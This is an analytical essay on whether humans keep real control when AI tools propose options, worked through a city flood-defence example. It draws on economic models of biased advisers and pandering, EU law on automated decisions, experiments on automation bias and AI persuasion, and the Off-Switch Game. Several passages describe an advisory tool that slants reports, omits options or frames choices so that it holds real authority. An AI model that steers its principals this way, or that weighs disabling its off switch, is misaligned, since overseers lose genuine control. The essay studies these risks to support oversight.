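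An informed council picks its own favourite, whatever the tool proposes. If only the tool is informed, the council approves its proposal, because that is worth *αB* on average and the council could otherwise only guess or do nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of its effort, the council can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9, *α* is 0.7 and *B* is 100. The council then makes its own choice 20% of the time, approves the tool's choice 72% of the time and does nothing 8% of the time. Its expected payoff is 20 + 50.4 = 70.4. If it had delegated the decision outright, it would get the tool's choice whenever the tool was informed and its own only when the tool was not, for an expected payoff of 63 + 2 = 65. The right to overrule is worth the difference of 5.4, and it affects the result only in the 18% of cases where the council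 and the tool are both informed.

Approving the tool's proposal is rational in this model, and the council has less reason to study the projects as the tool improves. Each extra unit of probability that the council is informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B*, which is 37 in the example. If the tool becomes always informed and *α* rises to 0.9, this value falls to 10. A sensible council will then study less and approve more, but its approvals will do less harm because the tool's choices are closer to what the council wants.

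Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report, and usually have to approve it. A council that first sees a flood plan on the night of the vote is in much the same position.

An uninformed council still has some leverage if it can verify what the tool reports. If one of the serious proposals would harm the city, the council can refuse to approve any proposal without proof that it is not the harmful one. This works for claims engineers can check, such as how much water a wall holds back, but not for claims about where people will want to live in 2100.

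The model also gives a reason to delegate to people that hardly applies to software. People make less effort to find good projects if they expect to be overruled, so giving them authority can improve their work. Athey, Bryan and Gans apply this to a choice between a human and an AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation that wants its staff to keep learning about a problem is more likely to let them decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable, even though the AI's choices would fit the organisation's aims better.

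Deep uncertainty doesn't quite fit Aghion and Tirole's assumptions. Nobody can learn what every flood plan would yield by 2100, and the council may have no idea what *α* is. Doing nothing is also unsafe, since it could cost the city 400. Still, the model shows that a right to overrule gives the council little control if it has no independent view of the options.

### Advice from someone with other aims

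An adviser whose aims differ from those of the person deciding can also slant what it reports. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such an adviser, though it knows the facts, in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the right height for the city's wall is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 metres. A consultant knows the right height but wants a wall 40 cm higher, perhaps because of a commission on concrete, and the council knows about this bias. If the council believed every recommendation, its wall would be 40 cm too high. If it subtracted 40 cm each time, the consultant would add another 40 cm. The council therefore can't rely on any exact figure.

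The council can rely on a report of whether the right height is below or above 1.2 metres. It then builds to the middle of the reported range, 0.6 or 2.6 metres. If the right height is exactly 1.2 metres, the consultant wants 1.6, which is one metre from either height, and so gains nothing by lying. If the right height is lower, the consultant prefers to report the low range, and if it is higher, the high one.

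*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) gives formulas that let us compare this with other arrangements. Below, "typical error" means the square root of the average squared error.

| Arrangement | Average squared error (m²) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The council decides alone and builds 2 metres | 1.33 | 1.15 m |
| The council asks the consultant, then decides | 0.49 | 0.70 m |
| The consultant decides | 0.16 | 0.40 m |
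| The consultant decides, up to a limit of 3.6 metres | 0.14 | 0.37 m |

In this set-up, delegating to the consultant is better than asking for advice as long as the advice conveys any information, which it does until the consultant's bias reaches a quarter of the range, or one metre here. Delegating is still better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 1.15 metres. In the best arrangement, the council decides which heights are acceptable and the consultant picks one. An options tool reverses these roles, since the adviser draws up the list and the council picks from it.

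Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a principal prefers delegating a decision to asking for advice and then deciding, unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for the fallback, which depends on people being able to reject the options they are offered.

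A veto can backfire even when both sides agree on which project is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) gives an example, adapted here to the city. A marshland scheme is worth either 1 or 7, and a wall either 4 or 6, with equal chances. The adviser knows what each project is worth and values them as the council does, but gets nothing if the council keeps things as they are, which is worth 5.2 to the council. If the adviser always recommended the better project, the council would accept the marshland, knowing it was worth 7, but would refuse the wall, which would be worth only 5 on average.

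The adviser therefore starts to favour marshland, recommending it a third of the time when marshland is worth 1 and the wall 4. The wall is now worth 5.2 on average when the adviser recommends it, and the council accepts that recommendation one time in four. The council expects 5.75 from this arrangement. If it gave up its veto, it would always get the better project, which is worth 6 on average. The adviser is pandering, since it distorts its recommendations towards whichever project looks better once recommended.

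A biased tool's comparisons can still be informative if the options look alike beforehand. In an example from Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a seller with two goods wants to make a sale and earns the same from either. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that a good is excellent, but can believe the seller about which one is better. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds and also leaves the buyer better off. Similarly, a city might be able to trust a biased tool on which of two similar walls is better, but not on whether it needs a wall.

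These results assume an adviser who knows the truth and adjusts what it reports to how people will respond. An AI system may be biased without making such adjustments. If a tool simply adds 40 cm to every estimate, a council that knows this can subtract it and build the right wall, so asking is better than delegating. But the company that built the tool may adjust it to how customers respond, and Ottaviani shows what can happen when some of them take advice literally. If half of all councils do and the adviser can't tell which, it exaggerates by 80 cm instead of 40. The careful councils subtract this and learn the right height, while the trusting ones get walls 80 cm too high.

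### How the list can decide

A tool can also change the outcome without reporting anything false. In the sea-wall table, the council minimised its maximum regret by choosing the low wall. Suppose the tool adds the option of moving the exposed districts inland. The move would cost the city 300 after a small or medium rise, but only 10 after a large one, because the state would reimburse the rest.

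| Option | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Low wall | 50 | 80 | 150 | 50 | 140 |
| No wall | 0 | 120 | 400 | 300 | 390 |
| Relocation | 300 | 300 | 10 | – | 300 |

Adding relocation to the options lowers the best available cost from 100 to 10 if there is a large rise. The low wall's regret in that case grows from 50 to 140, so the council now picks the high wall, even though neither wall's costs have changed. Someone who wanted the high wall could have got it by proposing relocation.

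The council could avoid this by using expected cost or Wald's rule, because adding an option doesn't change how either one ranks the others. But it might have good reason to keep using regret. If the state's offer is real, a city that builds the low wall and then faces a large rise has missed a chance to pay only 10. Leaving relocation off the list would also have influenced the choice, so a council that uses regret can't get a neutral list.

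Leaving out an option can change the council's choice under any decision rule, because the council can't choose a plan it has never heard of. Aghion and Tirole's agent likewise tells the principal only about the projects it decides to disclose. Leaving out a possible future can matter as much. If the tool drops the large rise from the original table as too unlikely, the maximum regrets are 100 for the high wall, 50 for the low wall and 40 for no wall, so a council that minimizes maximum regret builds nothing.

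If a council stops at the first acceptable option, the order of the options can decide what it builds. With a limit of 150, both walls are acceptable in every future, so the council builds whichever the tool lists first. Order can also decide a vote among people who read everything carefully. Suppose a third of the council prefers the high wall to the low wall and the low wall to none. Another third prefers the low wall, then none, then the high wall, and the rest prefer none, then the high wall, then the low wall. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result.

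If the tool's first choice is the default and goes ahead unless the council objects within a month, a council that can't agree has in effect accepted it. Wording can also draw attention to different parts of the same table. The low wall can be described as "saves 50 if the sea barely rises" or "costs 50 more if it rises a lot", and a busy council may read only one description. Park (2026) notes in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off.

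Park also argues that the companies that train commercial models limit which recommendations their customers can get. A customer can change the prompt but not the training. To formalise this, Park assumes a limit *κ* on how far a model can move from its usual answers, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a model recommends an option with probability *p* under neutral wording, nobody can get it to favour the alternative unless

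*κ* ≥ ½ ln(1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))).

The required *κ* rises from about 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 to about 2.76 when *p* is 0.999, so stronger initial preferences are much harder to reverse.

Park tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama on 20 decisions with two options each. Only one version of Llama had gone through alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. That version was much less able to change its recommendation when a change in circumstances justified it. Alignment also changed which stakeholders the model favoured, but did not make it neutral between them. The evidence for how alignment affects GPT and Claude is indirect, because nobody outside the companies can test those models without their alignment training.

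A fixed recommendation is sometimes good, because a tool that dropped its safety margins as soon as the mayor mentioned the budget would be dangerous. But if a council keeps rewording its request and the tool recommends a wall each time, the council can't easily tell whether the recommendation reflects the evidence or the tool's training.

### Choice, strategy and structure

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which an AI can take part in a decision. The relocation example shows why the distinction matters. The council still made the choice, but the result depended on how someone else had structured the problem.

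| Level | General question | For the city |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which available option is best? | High wall or low wall? |
| Strategy | How should one choose? | Minimise regret, use expected cost, wait or delegate? |
| Structure | What are the goals, alternatives and criteria? | Is relocation on the list, and does the harbour count for more than its market price? |

A tool that ranks the city's plans by expected cost leaves the council only the choice among them. If the council can change the ranking rule, it also controls the strategy. To control the structure of the decision, it has to be able to add relocation as an option, question the cost estimates or change the goals.

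Research on AI advice mostly concerns the choice between given options. In a typical study, researchers vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure whether people's reliance on it changes to match. Benk and Sokol object that this goal, called calibrated trust, presupposes a known right answer. They add that an AI may change what its users believe or want, and with it the standard they use to judge the AI. They also object that calibration takes the options and goals as given, so a person can trust a tool to exactly the right degree while using it on the wrong problem.

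One reply is that researchers need a better mathematical account of reliance. Guo and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people with an ideally rational user who has known goals and updates probabilities correctly. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after someone has settled the decision problem.

Their criticism is strong for a complete flood plan but weaker for its parts. The city can check a tool's forecasts of next year's tides, and a planner who trusts them too much is making an ordinary calibration error. The problem comes when someone accepts the tool's list of plans because its tide forecasts have been reliable.

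### Four designs for an options tool

Tools differ in how much of a decision they leave to their users. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a tool that gives evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses but makes no recommendation. The table compares this design with three more familiar ones.

| Design | What the tool settles | What the council can do |
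|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | The options, the rule and the choice | Accept or refuse |
| Ranked list | The options and the rule | Pick an option lower on the list |
| Unranked set with trade-offs | The options, futures and measures | Apply its own rule |
| Evidence on the council's own hypotheses | Which evidence to show | Propose options and weigh the evidence |

Whether a single recommendation leaves the choice to the AI, as Benk and Sokol say, depends partly on what happens if the council refuses it. Refusing is a real option if the council can go back to its engineers and still build the wall in time, but probably not if the only alternative is no wall and the storm season starts next month.

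A ranked list shows the council more plans, but the order already contains a judgement. With the best-guess probabilities, ranking by expected cost puts building no wall first, then the low wall, then the high wall. Wald's rule reverses this order. A tool could print both rankings side by side, which would show the council that it has to choose a rule.

An unranked table of costs avoids that problem for three or four plans. The tool can leave out any plan that is worse than another in every future. But a computer search may return hundreds of plans that pass this test. Somebody then has to cut them to a number people can read, and choosing which to drop is again a judgement about what matters.

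With Miller's design, the council might propose that restored marshland would protect the harbour well enough. The tool would supply records of marshes that reduced storm waves, along with evidence that marshes do little against a permanent rise in sea level. Because the council starts from its own ideas, the tool has less power over the list of options. But the tool can still omit evidence, and the council won't ask about relocation if it never thinks of it. The design also takes more work, which matters if the council turned to the tool because it was overloaded.

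Combining the designs can offset some of these weaknesses. The council could write down its own options and goals before it sees the tool's, ask the tool for evidence on each, and only then ask what it has missed. If the tool suggests relocation, the council can compare the results with and without that option. The comparison will show how the list of options affects the result, though not which list is right.

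### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Applying this rule requires determining whether a person or a machine made the decision. The exceptions are when a contract requires such processing, a specific law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

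Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing just by having an employee approve every result. The guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in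 protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and so couldn't explain it.

This test covers real authority as well as formal authority. The lender was free to ignore the score, but that didn't settle who had decided. The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove reliance on it, because a careful loan officer might study every application and usually reach the same result.

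Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

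Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act helps the city much. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals, and a tool that compares flood plans would probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. Article 14 of the AI Act also focuses on whether people can reject an output. An overseer might be free to reject every plan on the list but unable to discover that the tool left out relocation.

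### When a person holds the final judgement

A person has effective control over a decision when the outcome depends on what they think. For example, a city council has control if the city would have built something different had the council judged the plans differently. A council that approves every proposal may still have control if it would have rejected a bad one. A council that occasionally rejects plans at random has no control, because its rejections don't depend on what it thinks of the plans.

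*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets out conditions for research teams that also suit a council. It treats a person's approval as substantive only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for results they couldn't control. The paper adds that explanations and confidence scores alone have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

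The models and the relocation example suggest some more specific conditions for the city:

- The council has a source of information that doesn't depend on the tool, such as its own engineers or residents who know the river, and enough time to use it.
- It can add options, futures and goals, and see how the result changes.
- It knows which rule produced any ranking and can apply another.
- It can ask what the tool considered and left out, and have someone check the answer.
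- It can reject every plan on the list without facing a disaster as the only alternative.

The last condition can stop holding over time. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who lets a project start and can stop it later at a cost. The principal will stop it only if the alternative is better by more than that cost. If abandoning a half-built wall costs the city 40, the council will finish it even after learning that another plan would have been better by 30.

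The council can test whether it meets these conditions before it relies on the tool. An auditor could add a plan with a known flaw to the list, such as a wall that traps the river behind the town, and see whether anyone objects. The auditor could also remove a plan that the engineers consider promising and see whether anyone asks for it. If the council notices the flawed wall but not the missing plan, it can judge the plans on the list but still depends on the tool to supply them.

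## What people do with AI advice and options in experiments

An audit like that would be hard to run on real councils, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which an AI gives advice and people then make the final choice. These experiments show how well people catch the AI's mistakes when somebody knows the right answer.

People can make two opposite mistakes with AI advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, even when contrary evidence is at hand. A council shows this bias if it approves a recommended wall although its own engineer has reported that the wall would trap the river, or if it overlooks the river because the tool did not flag it. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have helped. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes appropriate reliance as relying on the AI when it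 is correct and on oneself when it is not.

### People with AI against the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The review expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

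In more than 95% of these systems, people made the final decision after hearing from the AI, as in the fallback. The loss occurred mainly in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19). That gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

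The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One research team had used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

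That explanation is plausible, and it is a problem for a council that distrusts its own judgement, because having the final say helps most when the person who has it is already the better judge.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update that covers only generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), and found much the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with an effect size of 0.35. Better models have therefore not yet made the combination outperform both. These results call for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers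 at each stage. The second comparison also rests on 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, and results varied widely between experiments.

### Adopting an answer without checking it

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, on how closely people check a chatbot's answers. The experiments used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The best-known question in that test is what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, although ten cents comes to mind at once.

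Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with working without a chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The gap between these two conditions has a Cohen's *h* of 0.81, which is large. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Overall performance changed under time pressure, and when participants were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, but the pattern remained.

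Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiments are good evidence that many people did not check the answers, but they don't show that consulting the chatbot was unwise. Someone who relies on a chatbot that is usually right will do badly in an experiment that secretly makes it wrong. If correct answers still raise accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones still lower it by 15, using a chatbot that is right with probability *a* changes accuracy by 25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) points, which is a gain whenever *a* is above 37.5%.

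Deep uncertainty often calls for admitting that one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw a model's advice were less willing to do this, even when they were paid for accuracy. The model's answers were almost always wrong. If the city's council recognises that it doesn't know how far the sea will rise, it has a reason to hedge, wait or build a wall it can raise later. A fluent AI forecast of the sea level in 2100 could make the council drop that caution even if the forecast added no knowledge.

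### Advice that argues for an option

A tool that offers options may also argue for one of them, and current systems argue very well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

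The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

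The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Counting the good points the tool makes is therefore a poor way for a council to judge a flood plan.

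When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This is reassuring about opinions but less so about decisions, because a council that signs a contract for the wall on the night of the presentation will still have the wall after its enthusiasm fades.

These AI systems were instructed to persuade, but a tool that compares options need not be. A change of mind on a policy question is also not necessarily an error, because the participants may have learned something. Still, this experiment comes closer than the others to a dispute about values, and it shows that a tool can change the views people use to judge its options.

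### Several options instead of one

The fallback assumes that people do better with a list than with a single recommendation, but few studies have tested this directly. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) comes close. In the study, 2,751 people identified objects in blurred pictures with help from a tool that listed several possible labels. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also pick a label outside it.

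That result counts against the fallback's requirement that people be able to reject everything on offer, but only where the list is very good. The researchers could tune their list on pictures with known labels until it nearly always contained the right label, but nobody can tune a list of flood plans that way. If the list leaves out relocation, a council that must choose from it can't add that option.

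### Managers, consultants and doctors

Field studies are closer to large worlds, because nobody gives participants a list of options. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Over five months the mentor made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%. This fits the finding that good judges benefit most from having the final say, though business owners who do well also differ in other ways, such as how much money they have to act on advice.

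Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On a business case chosen because the AI of the time handled it badly, consultants with access to the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those without it. Their professional training did not prevent this. A current model might well solve that case, but the consultants' difficulty in recognising the AI's weaknesses would matter again on harder cases.

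Long use of an AI tool may also weaken the judgement people need to overrule it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28% to 22%, though other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

Reliance on AI can also fall again. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students. Some felt unprepared and let AI make decisions for them, which made them depend on it more. Others took decisions back after their teachers gave them more time and some instruction in working with AI. These accounts suggest that time and training, both scarce in an overloaded council, affect how much people rely on AI, but they can't show how common either path is.

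### Remedies and their costs

Bo and colleagues compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify the information, with the words the model was least sure of highlighted, or with the stated answer removed so that participants had to work it out from the argument.

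The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, give the share of cases in which people would correctly follow or reject the advice if half or nine tenths of it were good.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right decisions, half good | Right decisions, nine tenths good |
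|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

With plain advice, people followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, so they barely told the two apart. Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject more bad advice, but apparently more good advice too, though the latter effect could be chance. On these figures, highlighting helps only if less than about 56% of the advice is good. A remedy that helps people use a poor tool may therefore do harm when the tool is good, and a council under deep uncertainty doesn't know how good its tool is.

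The reminder worked best here and took almost no extra time, but Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it. On the jar task, none of the remedies significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad. Leaving the answer implicit nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice. On the logic questions, people's confidence also rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject advice than when they were right to.

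To commit first, each council member would write down a preferred plan and the reasons for it, then open the AI tool's list, then record any change of mind. People in the experiment by Bo and colleagues committed first and still followed more than half of the bad advice, so committing isn't enough. Because everyone did it, the experiment can't show how much it helped. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this step and two alternatives with 199 people choosing which ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a busy council might switch them off.

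The wait in that experiment lasted seconds and gave people time to think before the advice arrived. A council could also wait after the advice, reviewing it one month and voting the next. The persuasive effect faded over several months, which gives some reason to expect this to help, but nobody measured whether participants judged the issues better afterward. Waiting also costs the city money if flooding continues in the meantime.

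A second AI system can argue against the first one's recommendation before people decide. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that this can help groups rely on an AI more appropriately, usually without adding much to their perceived workload. But if people respond to the number of claims rather than their accuracy, as the persuasion results suggest they might, a fluent second system can talk a council out of a good plan as easily as a bad one. Both systems should at least have the same length limit, and an engineer should check the claims that matter.

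**Displayed confidence.** In the 2024 experiment *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. In research by Mark Steyvers, reported by UC Irvine (2025), people trusted longer explanations more even when they were no more accurate. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

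Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't always make them more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking it word by word made people agree with the model more often. Marking it for each relation the answer asserted didn't change agreement, but people checked less for themselves, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. A further problem under deep uncertainty is that nobody can check whether a model's 70% confidence in a claim about 2100 is justified.

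Dividing the work may be more promising than any of these. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. For the city, the AI might run the simulations while the council decides what the harbour is worth.

### What tasks with known answers can show

Nearly all of these experiments need a correct answer to count mistakes, and nobody can look one up for a flood plan for 2100. Even when there is a correct answer, scoring people against it can mislead. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers may call a choice biased only if the participants had enough information to work out the best choice.

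The main example is a study of booking flights. Suppose a participant scores 0.5 for booking a flight that leaves on time and −1 for booking one that is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If the chance of a delay is *p*, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*p* and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3*p*, so booking is better when *p* is below about 36%. To apply this rule, participants need to know the scores and be able to estimate *p*. If researchers tell them only that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, they also need to know how common delays are.

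Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine of them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information about the problem in at least one condition. In many cases, what researchers called over-reliance may therefore have been participants making reasonable guesses about a problem that had not been fully described to them.

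Benk and Sokol agree that such problems are often badly specified, but they object to requiring known probabilities and scores before a study can support a verdict on people's decisions. Under that rule, researchers couldn't judge the decisions that matter most, where nobody knows either. Both points seem right, because the city can't fully specify its problem, and a researcher without some standard can't say that a council chose badly.

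Some of the findings should still apply under deep uncertainty, because whether people check an answer, admit ignorance or grow more confident after reading advice doesn't depend on whether a correct answer exists. Deep uncertainty probably makes matters worse, since it removes the feedback that might teach people when to overrule a tool. The size of the loss from leaving people in charge doesn't carry over, because the figure of 0.35 compares people with AIs on tasks that researchers could score, and nobody knows whether people or AIs would be better at planning for 2100.

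### An experiment on the fallback itself

A better test would use a standard that doesn't require knowing the best plan. Researchers could include plans that people can reject without knowing any probabilities, such as a wall that costs twice as much as an identical one.

Suppose researchers recruit local officials and give them a brief about an invented coastal town. The brief contains three rival models of the sea, no agreed probabilities, and statements from residents who disagree about what the harbour is worth. The researchers tell participants that they will lose points for choosing a plan if another plan beats it in every future and by every measure of value, and that they may request a further study at a stated cost. Participants could then work out which choices are mistakes, as Hullman and colleagues require, though several plans would remain defensible.

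The researchers would assign each official at random to one of five arrangements:

1. no AI;
2. one recommendation, to accept or refuse;
3. a ranked list;
4. an unranked list with the trade-offs;
5. delegation, in which the AI's choice takes effect.

Half of the officials in each of the first four groups would write down their goals and a preferred plan before seeing anything else. Every list would include one plan with a flaw that can be found in the brief, such as a wall that traps the river, and would omit one plan that a careful reader could construct. The researchers would also randomly choose which defensible plan the AI favoured.

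Three measurements would then help test the fallback. The share of officials who choose the flawed plan shows whether they catch bad reasoning. The share who propose the missing plan shows whether they can think of options that aren't on the list. If their choices follow the AI's randomly assigned favourite more closely than the goals they wrote down, they have little control over the decision, even though they have the right to make it. Comparing officials' choices from the lists with decisions delegated to the AI would show whether giving humans the final judgement prevents more mistakes than it adds, at least for mistakes of this kind.

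The experiment would be expensive because it would need nearly 1,500 officials, about 290 in each group, to distinguish reliably between a group in which 20% choose the flawed plan and one in which 30% do. Researchers could recruit fewer by giving each official several towns to plan for. But they could only plant flaws they had thought of themselves, so the experiment would not show how officials or an AI cope with a hazard that nobody has foreseen.

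## Whether people who judge badly should still have the last word

An experiment like that would support delegation if it showed officials adding more mistakes than they prevented. If people judge badly under deep uncertainty and an AI judges somewhat better, it seems the AI should make the final judgement, because a human veto would only let people spoil good decisions. Existing experiments give this argument some support. When the AI was the better judge, people with the final say usually did worse than the AI alone. Defenders of human control can reply that even a fallible person's veto often improves results, or that people should keep the last word for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

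### When a veto improves results

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the veto as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only at what is good for the person, but it is unsure how good the action would be. If it had other aims, the earlier results on delegates with different values would apply. Because the robot and the person share an aim, the same calculation shows when the robot should leave its off switch working and when the person gains from having one.

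If the person always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, having the robot wait for the person's decision never makes the expected result worse. It improves the expected result whenever the action could be good or bad, even if the robot is nearly certain that it is good. But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would be less safe if the toddler could switch it off.

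Suppose a city's AI proposes opening a sluice to let the tide into a marsh. Opening it is worth 4 with probability 0.9 and −6 with probability 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.0 on average. Suppose the AI instead asks an official and follows the answer, which is wrong with probability *e* both when the action is good and when it is bad. Asking is then worth 3.6(1 − *e*) − 0.6*e*, or 3.6 − 4.2*e*, which is more than 3.0 only if *e* is below about 0.14. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, acting at once is worth 0 and asking is worth 2.4 − 4.8*e*, so asking is better whenever *e* is below 0.5.

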